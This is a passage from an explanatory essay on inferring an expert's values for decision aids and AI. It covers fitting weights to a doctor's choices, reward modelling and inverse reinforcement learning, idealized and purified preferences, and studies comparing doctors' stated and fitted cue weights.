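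P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(a − b)))

The term w·(a − b) is the difference between the two patients' weighted scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. A difference of 1 makes it 0.73, and a difference of 3 makes it 0.95.

The weights in this model don't have to add up to 100, because their overall size determines how consistently the doctor picks the higher-scoring patient. Weights of 7, 2.5 and 0.5 are in the same proportions as her fitted 70, 25 and 5. With these smaller weights, Patient A, with high cholesterol, scores exactly 1 point higher than Patient B, with the bad family history, so she would pick A 73 percent of the time. If all three weights were three times as large, she would have the same priorities but would pick A 95 percent of the time.

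A statistician estimates the weights by finding the ones that make the doctor's actual choices, taken together, as probable as possible. A computer can start from any weights and correct them repeatedly. If the current weights give probability p to a choice she made, that choice changes them by (1 − p) times the difference between the chosen patient's cues and the rejected patient's. Surprising choices therefore tend to change the weights more than expected ones. Any set of weights that no small change can improve is also the best overall, so the computer won't settle on a second-best answer.

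Suppose the doctor makes three choices, each between patients with the same family history. Let r be her weight on cholesterol divided by her weight on blood pressure.

| Patient she picks | Patient she passes over | What follows if she made no slip |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol higher by 0.2 | Blood pressure higher by 0.3 | r is above 1.5 |
| Blood pressure higher by 0.4 | Cholesterol higher by 0.1 | r is below 4 |
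| Cholesterol higher by 0.2 | Blood pressure higher by 0.5 | r is above 2.5 |

If she makes no mistakes, r is between 2.5 and 4. That range includes the ratio of 2.8 from her past ratings (70 to 25) but excludes the ratio of about 1.7 from the values she stated (50 to 30).

But the model assumes that she sometimes slips, so three choices are much weaker evidence of her weights. Her three choices have a joint probability of 0.20 under weights of 7 and 2.5 and 0.13 under weights of 5 and 3, a difference hardly large enough to tell the two pairs apart. If she made the same three choices ten times, her record would be about 70 times as probable under the first pair as under the second.

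More choices of this kind still wouldn't show how much weight she gives family history. It was equal within each pair, so it cancels out, and she could care about it more than anything else or not at all. The choices also can't show where her cut-off lies, because she could rank one patient above another and still think that both should get the drug, or that neither should.

The three choices also aren't enough to estimate how consistent the doctor is. Some weights predict all three correctly, and making those weights larger always improves the fit, so the computer would keep enlarging them without limit. The statistician needs either a penalty on large weights or a few choices in which the doctor contradicts herself.

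### Reward models and taxi routes

Chatbot developers use nearly the same equation in reward modelling. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A neural network learns to score answers so that the formula above, applied to the difference between two scores, predicts which answer people will pick. The developers then use the scores as rewards to train the chatbot. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, without having to write down what makes a good backflip.

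Inverse reinforcement learning uses what people do without being asked to compare options. The researcher assumes that people act roughly to obtain some reward, and works out what reward would explain their behavior. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to GPS records of taxi drivers. In their model, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(w·f), where f adds up features of the roads along it, such as their type and speed. With only two possible routes, this reduces to the doctor's equation. The method also has a problem similar to the one with family history. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior, since someone who cares about nothing has no reason to choose one action over another.

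Policy capturing fits a model to one judge at a time, but reward models usually pool many people's judgments. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Pooling can produce a policy that nobody holds. If half of a hospital's doctors always put Patient A first and the other half always put B first, the pooled model scores the two patients equally. Armstrong recommends fitting a separate model to each of five to ten experts and looking at where the models differ before combining them, perhaps by taking the median of each weight.

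A neural network can also learn rules that a weighted sum can't express, for instance that family history matters only when cholesterol is borderline. But the developer loses the short list of weights that a doctor or an ethics committee could read and dispute. Fitting a flexible function also takes far more comparisons than estimating three weights.

Inferring an expert's values from a sequence of actions raises a problem that single choices mostly avoid. A doctor who orders a cheap test today may be preparing for an expensive treatment next month. To infer her values from that decision, a researcher needs a model of what she expected the test to lead to. If the model is wrong, the researcher can misjudge her values without noticing.

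### Copying the decisions or copying the rule

An aid can copy an expert more literally, by doing whatever she would have done in each case, errors included. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning, or behavioral cloning. Under the weights of 7, 2.5 and 0.5, the doctor picks Patient B over Patient A 27 times in 100. An aid that imitated her faithfully would also pick B that often, while an aid that followed her fitted policy would pick A every time.

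For a prediction task, the fitted policy is attractive because it removes random variation, which can only lower accuracy, as Goldberg argued. A value task has no accuracy to lose, but the fitted policy still has the advantage of treating identical cases the same way. The doctor would find it hard to defend giving the drug to A on Tuesday and to B on Thursday when nothing about either of them had changed, and patients can reasonably object to having their treatment decided by chance when nobody intended that.

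However, a fitted policy can leave out consistent parts of an expert's judgment as well as slips. The second of Hoffman's judges of intelligence gave fairly repeatable ratings, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two occasions. Even after Hoffman allowed for the unreliability, the fitted policy, a weighted sum, missed about 18 percent of the variance in this judge's ratings. The judge had some steady habit that the weighted sum didn't include. An aid built on the fitted policy would omit that habit, whether it was foolish or the best part of the judge's expertise.

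The gap can be much larger. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 16 insurance agency managers judged job candidates on 66 cues. On cross-validation, the managers' fitted policies correlated with their judgments at 0.45 to 0.70, so even the best policy accounted for only about half of the variance. Some of the shortfall probably comes from estimating 66 weights from 200 cases. Before developers dismiss the rest as worthless, they can find out how much of it is random by showing experts some of the same cases twice, as Hoffman did.

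The list of cues determines which habits an aid can pick up. Suppose the doctor is stricter on Friday afternoons. A flexible imitator that has the time of each appointment could learn to be stricter then too, but a fitted policy that uses only three medical cues could not. If a bank's list includes the applicant's neighborhood, though, both kinds of aid will copy a loan officer's prejudice about it. Whoever draws up the list decides what may count as a reason, and that decision can't be derived from the expert's record.

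### Objections to the method

Many studies of fitted policies use cases on paper, where a mistake harms no one. They therefore lack the stakes that were supposed to make decisions better evidence than interviews. Hammond, following Brunswik, wanted researchers to sample cases from the settings where people actually make these judgments. Edwards admired Brunswik but thought that on this point he had drawn "an overblown conclusion from completely valid premises".

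Hoffman defended controlled cases by arguing that researchers can't find out how a judge combined information without knowing what information the judge had. A doctor in her clinic also sees things that may not be written down, such as how the patient walks in. Rheumatologists' judgments of real and paper patients closely agreed, which is some reassurance about using paper cases for tasks like theirs, but the match was looser for family doctors' test ordering. Where a hospital's records contain most of what the doctor saw, her real decisions seem a better source than paper cases.

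Risk factors tend to occur together in real records, which makes it harder to estimate the weight of each one. If two cues correlate at 0.9, the uncertainty in each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and reaching the same precision takes about five times as many cases. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* calls regression weights "notoriously unstable" and estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights. For the doctor's three cues, that means 45 to 60 patients. The bail study had nine cues and at most 34 different defendants per judge, fewer than four per cue. As a rough guide, Armstrong recommends at least 20 cases if the researcher can design them so that the cues are uncorrelated, and more than 100 if they come from real life.

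Unstable weights do little harm in an aid that only has to reproduce ordinary decisions. They matter when someone wants to read them as the doctor's priorities, or when a patient has high cholesterol and nothing else wrong. A developer can invent patients like that and ask the doctor about them, if she finds them believable. Her real decisions on common cases, together with her answers on a few dozen invented patients with rare combinations, would supply most of the missing information, though the invented cases again have no stakes.

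Experts often object that no weighted sum could describe how they think. One of Hoffman's examples is a counseling psychologist who judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores. He said he looked for an overall pattern, certain scores mattered only in pairs, and scores near the average hardly counted. Hoffman built a model from this description that multiplied the scores within two of the pairs and gave less weight to scores near the average. Its correlation with the psychologist's judgments was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum.

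Weighted sums do this well because they can approximate almost any rule in which more of a cue always raises the rating or always lowers it. When a cue doesn't work this way, researchers can often recode it, and Dawes makes such coding part of the method in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. Armstrong's example is hiring new PhDs. No publications is a bad sign, a few are good, and a great many make the committee suspect that the papers are poor. A weighted sum can handle this with two yes-or-no cues, one for having published at all and one for having published more than six papers.

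The reply is weaker for absolute rules. Suppose the doctor never prescribes the drug to anyone who has had a dangerous reaction to it, and rates all such patients at zero. If the patients with past reactions in her records would otherwise have averaged 0.3, regression gives a past reaction a weight of about −0.3. A new patient with a past reaction whose other cues add up to 0.95 then scores 0.65, above the cut-off of 0.62, and the aid recommends a drug that could kill him. A good overall fit would not reveal the problem, because such patients are rare. The doctor could have stated the rule in one sentence, so a sensible developer would ask her for her absolute prohibitions and use her decisions only to estimate the weights.

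## The case for copying what experts would decide under better conditions

When a developer overrides the regression because the doctor would never prescribe after a dangerous reaction, the developer is relying on a rule the doctor would stand by, even if her fitted weights imply otherwise. Supporters of idealization want to go much further. They think an aid should follow the rule the doctor would adopt if she knew more, caught her own mistakes and had time to think.

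A policy fitted to a doctor's past decisions is already mildly idealized, because it leaves out her random slips. An aid that follows it is more consistent than any real doctor. Few people object to this, because the doctor would probably disown those slips if someone showed them to her. But the same reasoning supports leaving out anything else in her record that she would disown.

### Correcting the doctor

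Her factual errors are the easiest to correct. Suppose her ratings follow her beliefs about the ten-year risk of a heart attack. She thinks going from the best to the worst level of cholesterol adds 28 percentage points of risk, compared with 10 for blood pressure and 2 for family history. These are her fitted weights of 70, 25 and 5 converted to percentage points, and her cut-off of 0.62 means she prescribes when the three cues together add at least 24.8 points. Then a large study finds that family history adds 10 points, not 2.

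| | Added risk, as she believes | Added risk, using the study |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| Patient B | 24.4 | 30.8 |

Patient B moves from just below the doctor's cut-off to ahead of A, although the doctor hasn't changed her view of how much risk justifies the drug. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a general version of this correction proposed by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. An analyst infers a person's beliefs from the gambles that person accepts, replaces those beliefs with the real frequencies, and works out what the person would then have chosen.

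The correction is right only if the low weight came from a false belief. The doctor might instead think it unfair to give people priority because of their relatives' illnesses. If so, the study gives her no reason to change. Her past ratings could be the same in both cases.

The next step is to remove cues the doctor would disown. Suppose the statistician adds a fourth cue, whether the patient has missed appointments, and the weights come out at 70 for cholesterol, 30 for blood pressure, 5 for family history and −10 for missed appointments. The doctor is embarrassed and wants the penalty gone. The statistician should keep the column while estimating the weights and then set its weight to zero. Deleting the column and fitting the model again would bring back the original weights of 70, 25 and 5. Patients who miss appointments tend to have worse blood pressure, so without the column, part of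 the penalty would be subtracted from the weight on blood pressure. (The numbers work out exactly if, with the other cues held fixed, patients with the worst blood pressure are 50 percentage points more likely to miss appointments than those with the best, and the other cues make no difference of their own.)

Whether the expert decides that a cue shouldn't count may depend on what she hears about it. If a colleague argues that patients who miss appointments often stop taking their pills, she might keep some of the penalty for missed appointments as a way to predict who will benefit.

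The last step is to let the doctor revise her principles and her judgments of cases against each other. The philosopher John Rawls called the end point of this process reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from considered judgments, which a person makes calmly, with the relevant facts and nothing to gain. The doctor looks for principles that would produce those judgments, and where the two conflict she may change either. She might start with the principle of treating whoever is at highest risk, then notice that it puts a dying man of 90 ahead of a woman of 50. She changes the principle to treating whoever stands to gain the most healthy years. The new principle ranks a fit 80-year-old below almost everyone, and she has to decide whether to accept this or change the principle again. Rawls also wanted people to consider rival principles and the arguments for them,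 which could lead her to give up judgments that first seemed obvious to her.

The statistician Leonard Savage left a candid account of revising his own judgments in this way. He had to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and separately between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
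| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

When Savage first saw the gambles as probabilities, he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. His own theory of rational choice forbids that combination. He saw why when he laid out the tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes within a pair, and the two pairs are identical on the other tickets. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, decided he would not, and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had corrected an error. But switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would also have made him consistent, as Infante and colleagues point out, so his theory didn't determine which preference he had to change.

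### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers have used imagined people with better knowledge to explain what makes an act right or a life good. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, vividly imagines everyone's situation, has no personal stake or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The observer doesn't have to resemble the doctor, so an aid based on Firth's theory should be the same whichever doctor the developer started with. Her decisions would be only evidence of what the observer would approve.

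Peter Railton's 1986 version still depends on the particular person. Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill, craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of himself and his circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. For Railton, a person's good is roughly what a fully informed version of that person would want for them.

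Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a similar account of what people have reason to do. His idealized person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes making her desires coherent. Smith expected all such people to converge on the same desires for the same circumstances. If he was right, the doctors in a hospital would no longer disagree if they were all idealized far enough.

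Both philosophers ask what the better-informed self would advise, which can differ from what she would do in her own case. A doctor who already knew everything about her patients would never order a blood test, so an aid that copied her behavior would never order one either. But she would tell her ordinary self, who knows less, to order the test.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that when a society adds up its members' welfare, it should count their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they survive those conditions. This second step can remove preferences that don't rest on any mistake. If the doctor knew all the facts, thought calmly and still wanted to punish people for missing appointments,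 Harsanyi would leave that wish out.

### Proposals for AI

Lists of what AI should follow now usually include informed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) names them alongside instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, interests and values. It also reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. For example, a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or thinking it worthwhile.

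The most ambitious proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", from 2004. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, began with the example of someone who wants a diamond and reaches for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense he wants box B, and a helpful AI would give him that one. Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity. A superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up closer together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

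Yudkowsky recognized that a person's extrapolated wishes might be unpredictable, contradict one another, or lie at a great "distance", meaning that nobody could easily explain them to the person as he is now. Distance would soon become a problem in a hospital. If an aid refused the drug to everyone over 70 because the doctor would favor that after a thousand years of thought, she could not defend the refusal to a patient and would have good reason to suspect a bug.

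Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg made a more practical proposal in *How AI Can AID Bioethics* (2021). They want AI to model people's moral judgments, then correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias. Their test case is allocating kidneys for transplant. Sinnott-Armstrong had already worked on a related problem, kidney exchange, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients who have willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another.

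As with the doctor, a developer can correct for ignorance, confusion and bias. A person choosing which patient gets a kidney is ignorant if he doesn't know how long a transplanted kidney lasts. He is confused if he loses track when the patients differ in six ways, and a model can keep track for him. If he says that race should not matter but his choices vary with it, he is biased by his own standard, and a developer can remove race from the model. Removing race puts his stated principle above his decisions, so the developer needs some reason to trust the principle more. Such a reason is easy to find for race and harder to find for most other cues.

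### One informed self or several

Railton's adviser has to know what it would be like to experience every option. In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati both doubted that one person could know this. Sobel uses the example of a first kiss, which he repeats in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009). Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what another would have been like as her first. If she forgets each kiss before the next, she can experience every one as a first kiss, but she can't remember the others to compare them.

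A doctor who has watched a patient die from a side effect may never again be able to judge that risk the way a colleague who has only read about it would. A decision aid could learn from both doctors, and it isn't clear that either is a better-informed version of the other.

Rosati also questioned why the informed self should have any authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Full information might change someone so much that her advice would seem to come from a stranger. Rosati also thought the account ties people to their current motives, even though their ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that ideals belong among a person's motives. The doctor's wish to be more patient with people who miss appointments would then help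 determine what her informed self wants. This seems a fair answer to the objection about ideals, but it doesn't address the example of the first kiss.

These objections are strongest against proposals that imagine an expert with full information. Reading one new study is unlikely to make the doctor a very different person, so a developer who only wants to correct her estimate of family history can set the objections aside.

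Changes in values are harder to set aside. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) accept informed preferences as a partial solution when people's preferences change because they learn facts or think harder. But preferences also change when people drift, choose a new way of life, or adapt to surroundings that may be oppressive or addictive, and the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones. If the doctor moves from a heart clinic to a hospice and comes to care more about comfort than survival, the developer of her aid can't choose between the two sets of values by asking which is more rational. Having the aid follow whatever she wants at the moment is also risky, because it may change what she wants.

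### Why correct attitudes at all

David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" objects to the whole procedure of idealizing a person's attitudes. Enoch compares it to checking a watch. Cleaning the watch or charging its battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a better watch couldn't be more accurate. Views like Railton's hold that a person's attitudes make things good for him, so it is unclear why they don't use the attitudes he actually has. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealize because actual desires give embarrassing answers, and that they can't justify idealizing without admitting that there is a right answer that doesn't depend on attitudes. He exempts those who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

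Enoch's watch analogy is a good argument for idealizing in prediction tasks. Heart attacks happen whatever the doctor thinks, so correcting her beliefs should make her forecasts more accurate. The puzzle about why we should idealize arises only in value tasks, and only for people who think the doctor's attitudes determine the right answer. Someone who thinks the doctor is trying to find out how much side effects really matter can apply the watch analogy to value tasks too.

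Sobel answers on behalf of people who base value on attitudes, arguing that a desire based on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not a desire for that object as it is. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing how badly they would get on, wants a marriage the two of them could not have. Sobel compares idealization to a careful ice cream tasting, where the organizers have people cleanse their palates between flavors and vary the order so that everyone learns what each flavor is like. The organizers can do this without any view about which flavor should win.

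Sobel's answer justifies giving people an accurate picture of their options, but it doesn't support every correction in use. Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences is more like the organizers of a tasting throwing out votes for pistachio because they disapprove of it. There may be excellent moral reasons to exclude malice, but doing so doesn't give people a more accurate picture of their options.

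Sobel is also writing about what is good for the person who has the desires, while the doctor is choosing for other people. Applied to her clinic, his argument is mainly a reason to tell patients what muscle pain or a heart attack is like and then ask what they want.

### Whether a rational agent lies underneath

Economists have their own version of idealization, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman named preference purification. When people's choices are inconsistent, economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on without those mistakes. One model that Infante and colleagues discuss closely resembles policy capturing. In this model, a consumer has a fixed true weight for each attribute of a product but gives extra weight to whichever attributes stand out. With enough observations, an economist can remove this distortion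 and recover the true weights.

Infante and colleagues think there may be no true weights to recover. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The framing seems a bad reason for so large a difference, but that doesn't show whether the first price was too high or the second too low. Similarly, suppose the doctor gives family history a weight of 20 when it appears at the top of the screen and 5 when it appears at the bottom. Its position shouldn't matter, but it's hard to say which weight reflects her real priorities.

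Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call the picture behind preference purification the "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser inside a shell of faulty psychology. To test it, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he makes no error of reasoning by taking the one at the front. In that case, Joe's choice doesn't depend on position because of faulty reasoning, and perfecting his reasoning wouldn't remove the dependence.

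Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. If someone cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, those facts seem enough to say that he would prefer fruit if he were fully rational. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) answered by adding detail to the example. The man, Joe, regrets eating cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had left his money at home and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. He cares about health, small pleasures, keeping resolutions and being spontaneous, and he weighs them differently in different places. Asking him which preference is his true one won't help if his answer also depends on where he is.

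A defender can instead define purified preferences as those of the nearest consistent version of a person, which avoids any claim about hidden psychology. But several consistent versions may be equally near. Someone who wants to be healthy and keeps choosing cake could become consistent by giving up either the cake or the goal of being healthy. Savage faced the same choice with his gambles. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* treats the underlying conflict as an impossibility result built on four axioms. Two of them are rival bases for inferring what is good for a person. One requires the preferences that count to be the same in every context, and the other gives authority to the consumer's own choices. If those choices change with the context, an economist can't fully respect both axioms.

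The critics' argument allows some correction. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more for the same electricity. The doctor makes the same kind of mistake if she misreads a cholesterol result or relies on an outdated risk figure. The critics' argument is strongest when she knows all the facts and her weights still change with the screen layout.

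Infante and colleagues describe what analysts do with such cases more modestly. In their example, a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The physician may need to adjust the answers until they fit a usable model. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation, and they don't object to it as long as nobody claims to have found what the patient really wanted. A developer who averages the doctor's weights of 20 and 5 for family history could describe the result in the same way. The aid needs a single weight, and the developer can reasonably choose 12.5 without claiming that it is the doctor's true weight.

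### Standards that come with the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that no individual's preferences, informed or not, are the right target for a general AI assistant. They think it should follow standards suited to its role, such as an ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A standard for a prescribing aid might require it to go by medical need, to mention side effects, and to ignore whether the doctor likes the patient. If, after long reflection, the doctor still wanted to penalize missed appointments, the aid would not do so. The standard would also stay in place when she moved to the hospice or retired.

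Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think copying preferences can work when a tool has a narrow job, such as helping people buy groceries or plan trips. People facing a limited choice without sharp moral dilemmas are often willing to trade one value against another. A program that scores patients for one drug also has a narrow job, but some of the choices it affects are the kind of dilemma they exclude.

A profession's standards can also be wrong. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90 percent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. An aid that followed doctors' standards at the time would have withheld the diagnosis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would presumably reply that nobody had negotiated this standard with the patients. But negotiators can be ignorant or confused too, so they need the same corrections as the doctor. And they would probably agree on something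 like "go by medical need", from which a program can't work out how many points of risk should outweigh a side effect.

### Who sets the conditions

A developer can observe a small idealization, in which the doctor reads the new study, spends an afternoon with her own records and decides what to change. This gives the developer a stated policy that she has had a chance to check, and researchers have run trials in which experts revise their weights this way. But she can't read every relevant study, live through each side effect and reflect for as long as it takes, so the developer has to predict what she would conclude if she did. No later event will show whether that prediction was right.

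Sobel uses this difficulty to defend philosophers against the charge of rigging their accounts. He says that anyone who wanted to guarantee a particular answer would be unlikely to choose a test whose result is so hard to know. This is persuasive about philosophers, but a developer building a product is in a different position, because nobody can refute a result they can't check. The company that makes the drug might define "fully informed" as knowing all the evidence of its benefits, and an insurer might add a course on hospital budgets. Both could truthfully say they were only giving her more information.

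Even people with no interest in the outcome influence it when they design the procedure. Suppose one analyst starts with the doctor's stated weights of 50, 30 and 20 and asks her how far her past decisions should move them. She settles on 52, 29 and 19. Another analyst starts with her fitted weights, asks how far her principles should move those, and gets 66, 26 and 8. She has seen the same facts and is happy with the result both times. With the cut-off at 0.62, only Patient B gets the drug under the first procedure, and only Patient A gets it under the second.

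## Whether experts can report their own cue weights

A developer would rarely have to choose between stated and fitted weights if experts could describe their own decisions accurately. Psychologists began testing this around 1960, and for decades most concluded that experts describe their decisions badly. In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies and found that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate the few cues that account for most of their judgments. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, cites a 1970 study in which students had four cues for rating nations. Ninety-eight percent said they had used all four, but according to their fitted policies, only 26 percent had.

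Other researchers made the same comparison with professionals, including Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman with stockbrokers in 1972. In a 1986 study, John Kirwan and colleagues had 89 rheumatologists judge paper patients described by ten cues. On average, the doctors' fitted weights accounted for 73 percent of the variance in their judgments, their stated weights for 39 percent, and equal weights for 41 percent. For 49 of the 89 doctors, equal weights predicted their judgments better than their stated weights did.

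### Thirty-five doctors and 130 imaginary patients

Many real doctors resemble the hypothetical one who says family history matters but hardly uses it. For *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues visited 35 general practitioners around Plymouth, England, and showed them the same 130 imaginary patients on a portable computer. Each patient had 13 cues, which included medical facts such as cholesterol level and diabetes as well as the patient's occupation, personality and attitude to treatment. The doctors rated, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely they would be to prescribe each patient a cholesterol-lowering drug.

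According to the instructions, every patient had already received the usual advice about diet and smoking, and the cholesterol level shown reflected any changes the patient had made. A program had generated the cues at random, with no two correlated at more than 0.20, which made the fitted weights easier to interpret.

After the last patient, an interviewer went through the 13 cues with the doctor. For each one, she described the two ends of its range and asked which would make the doctor more likely to prescribe. The doctor then rated from 0 to 10 how much the cue had influenced the decisions. Negative ratings in the table mean the doctor was less likely to prescribe to, for example, smokers or heavier patients. The table covers 34 interviews and the 33 doctors whose judgments were usable.

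| Cue | Doctors who said it influenced them (of 34) | Median stated rating | Doctors with a significant fitted weight (of 33) | Mean fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 9.0 | 31 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 7.0 | 22 | 0.15 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.06 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 6.0 | 8 | 0.06 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.09 |
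| Attitude to treatment | 27 | 6.0 | 16 | 0.17 |
| Smoking | 30 | −3.5 | 14 | −0.09 |
| Body weight | 26 | −3.5 | 8 | −0.07 |

Almost every doctor relied on cholesterol and said so. Family history got nearly as high a rating, but its average fitted weight was about a sixth of cholesterol's. Diabetes got the same median rating as family history but influenced three times as many doctors, a difference no one could have seen from the ratings alone.

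When Evans and colleagues plotted every stated rating against its fitted weight, the points formed a triangle. Cues that a doctor rated near zero nearly always had fitted weights near zero, but cues with high ratings had fitted weights anywhere from zero to very large. So doctors were usually right when they said a cue didn't matter, but they didn't always use the cues they said did.

Counting only significant weights exaggerates the problem somewhat. With 130 patients and 13 cues, a fitted weight typically had to be about 0.14 or more to count as significant, so some of the doctors who seemed to ignore family history may have given it a little weight. But the average weights, which don't depend on that threshold, are also small.

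The doctors did not hide the influence of smoking on their decisions, even though it might reflect badly on them. Nineteen said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, but only 11 had a significant negative weight for smoking. Some of the 19 thought treating a smoker's cholesterol was a waste of money because smoking was the greater danger. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient quit, or asked why they should help people who would not help themselves.

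Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew which risk factors mattered but could not weigh so many at once. If so, the doctors' stated policies describe what they were trying to do, and an aid that followed those policies would help them do it. The researchers called for clear guidelines backed by risk assessment aids.

### Where the stated weights come from

Harries, who conducted the interviews, considered a less flattering explanation, that the doctors were partly repeating what their profession had taught them. She predicted each doctor's judgments of the 130 patients twice, once from the doctor's stated weights and once from the fitted weights, and measured how closely the predictions for different doctors agreed within each set. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), agreement was 0.62 with the stated weights and 0.46 with the fitted weights. The result was similar for hormone replacement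 therapy (0.63 and 0.53), but for drugs that prevent migraine the two kinds of weights produced almost equal agreement.

If doctors learn the same risk factors from the same textbooks and then develop different habits, their stated policies should be more alike than their decisions. A developer who tries to copy one admired doctor by collecting her stated weights might then end up with a policy closer to the textbook than her decisions are.

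Another possibility is that people remember what they looked at and mistake that for what influenced them. Harries tested this with 30 of the doctors many months after the interviews. They judged imaginary patients again, with each cue hidden on the computer until they asked to see it. The typical doctor asked to see six or seven of the 13 cues per patient, but only about four had a significant effect on the average doctor's judgments.

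Harries then compared how often doctors opened each cue with the ratings they had given in the original interview, leaving out 11 doctors whose policies had changed or could not be fitted well. For the other 19, the ratings correlated at 0.65 with how often they opened each cue, but at only 0.46 with the fitted weights from the same task. Some of that difference arises because the doctors made these judgments months after giving the ratings. When Harries used ratings and fitted weights from the same session, the correlation rose to 0.55, still below 0.65.

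The two explanations are compatible, because training may also teach doctors which facts to look up. It can also be sensible to look at a cue that seldom changes the decision. A doctor may check every patient's family history in case a parent died of a heart attack at 40, and a regression over patients who mostly have no such history would then give the cue a small weight. Harries considered whether doctors were using the overrated cues in ways that a weighted sum can't capture, and rejected that as the explanation of the pattern.

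### Picking out one's own policy

People may know their policies without being able to put numbers on them, much as they can recognize a face they couldn't draw. To test this, the psychologists Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty had 40 students judge job offers on 19 cues in a 1989 experiment, then asked them to find their own policies in a set of fitted ones. The weights students stated before the task had a correlation of only 0.20 with their fitted weights, and those stated afterwards had a correlation of 0.44. Yet the students identified their own policies far more often than chance.

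In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) repeated the test with students who judged possible roommates, and many again identified their own policies. Students did best in the group whose members' judgments differed most. In three of the four groups, students were better at recognizing the weights they had stated than the weights fitted to their judgments.

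These results are good evidence that the students knew something about their fitted policies, because they had never seen those weights before. But recognizing a policy requires less knowledge than stating one. A student who cares about cleanliness far more than his classmates do can look for the policy with a high weight on cleanliness, even if he has no idea how much weight he gave the other cues. He might fail the same test if all his classmates cared about cleanliness as much as he did.

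Harries gave a similar test to 32 of the Plymouth doctors, about ten months after they made their judgments. Each doctor looked at bar charts of 12 policies and chose three that might be their own, so a doctor who guessed would include the right one a quarter of the time. For the cholesterol drugs, 17 of 30 doctors found their fitted policy and 18 of 30 found their stated one. For migraine drugs, where the doctors' policies were more alike, 12 of 30 found their fitted policy and 12 of 30 found their stated one.

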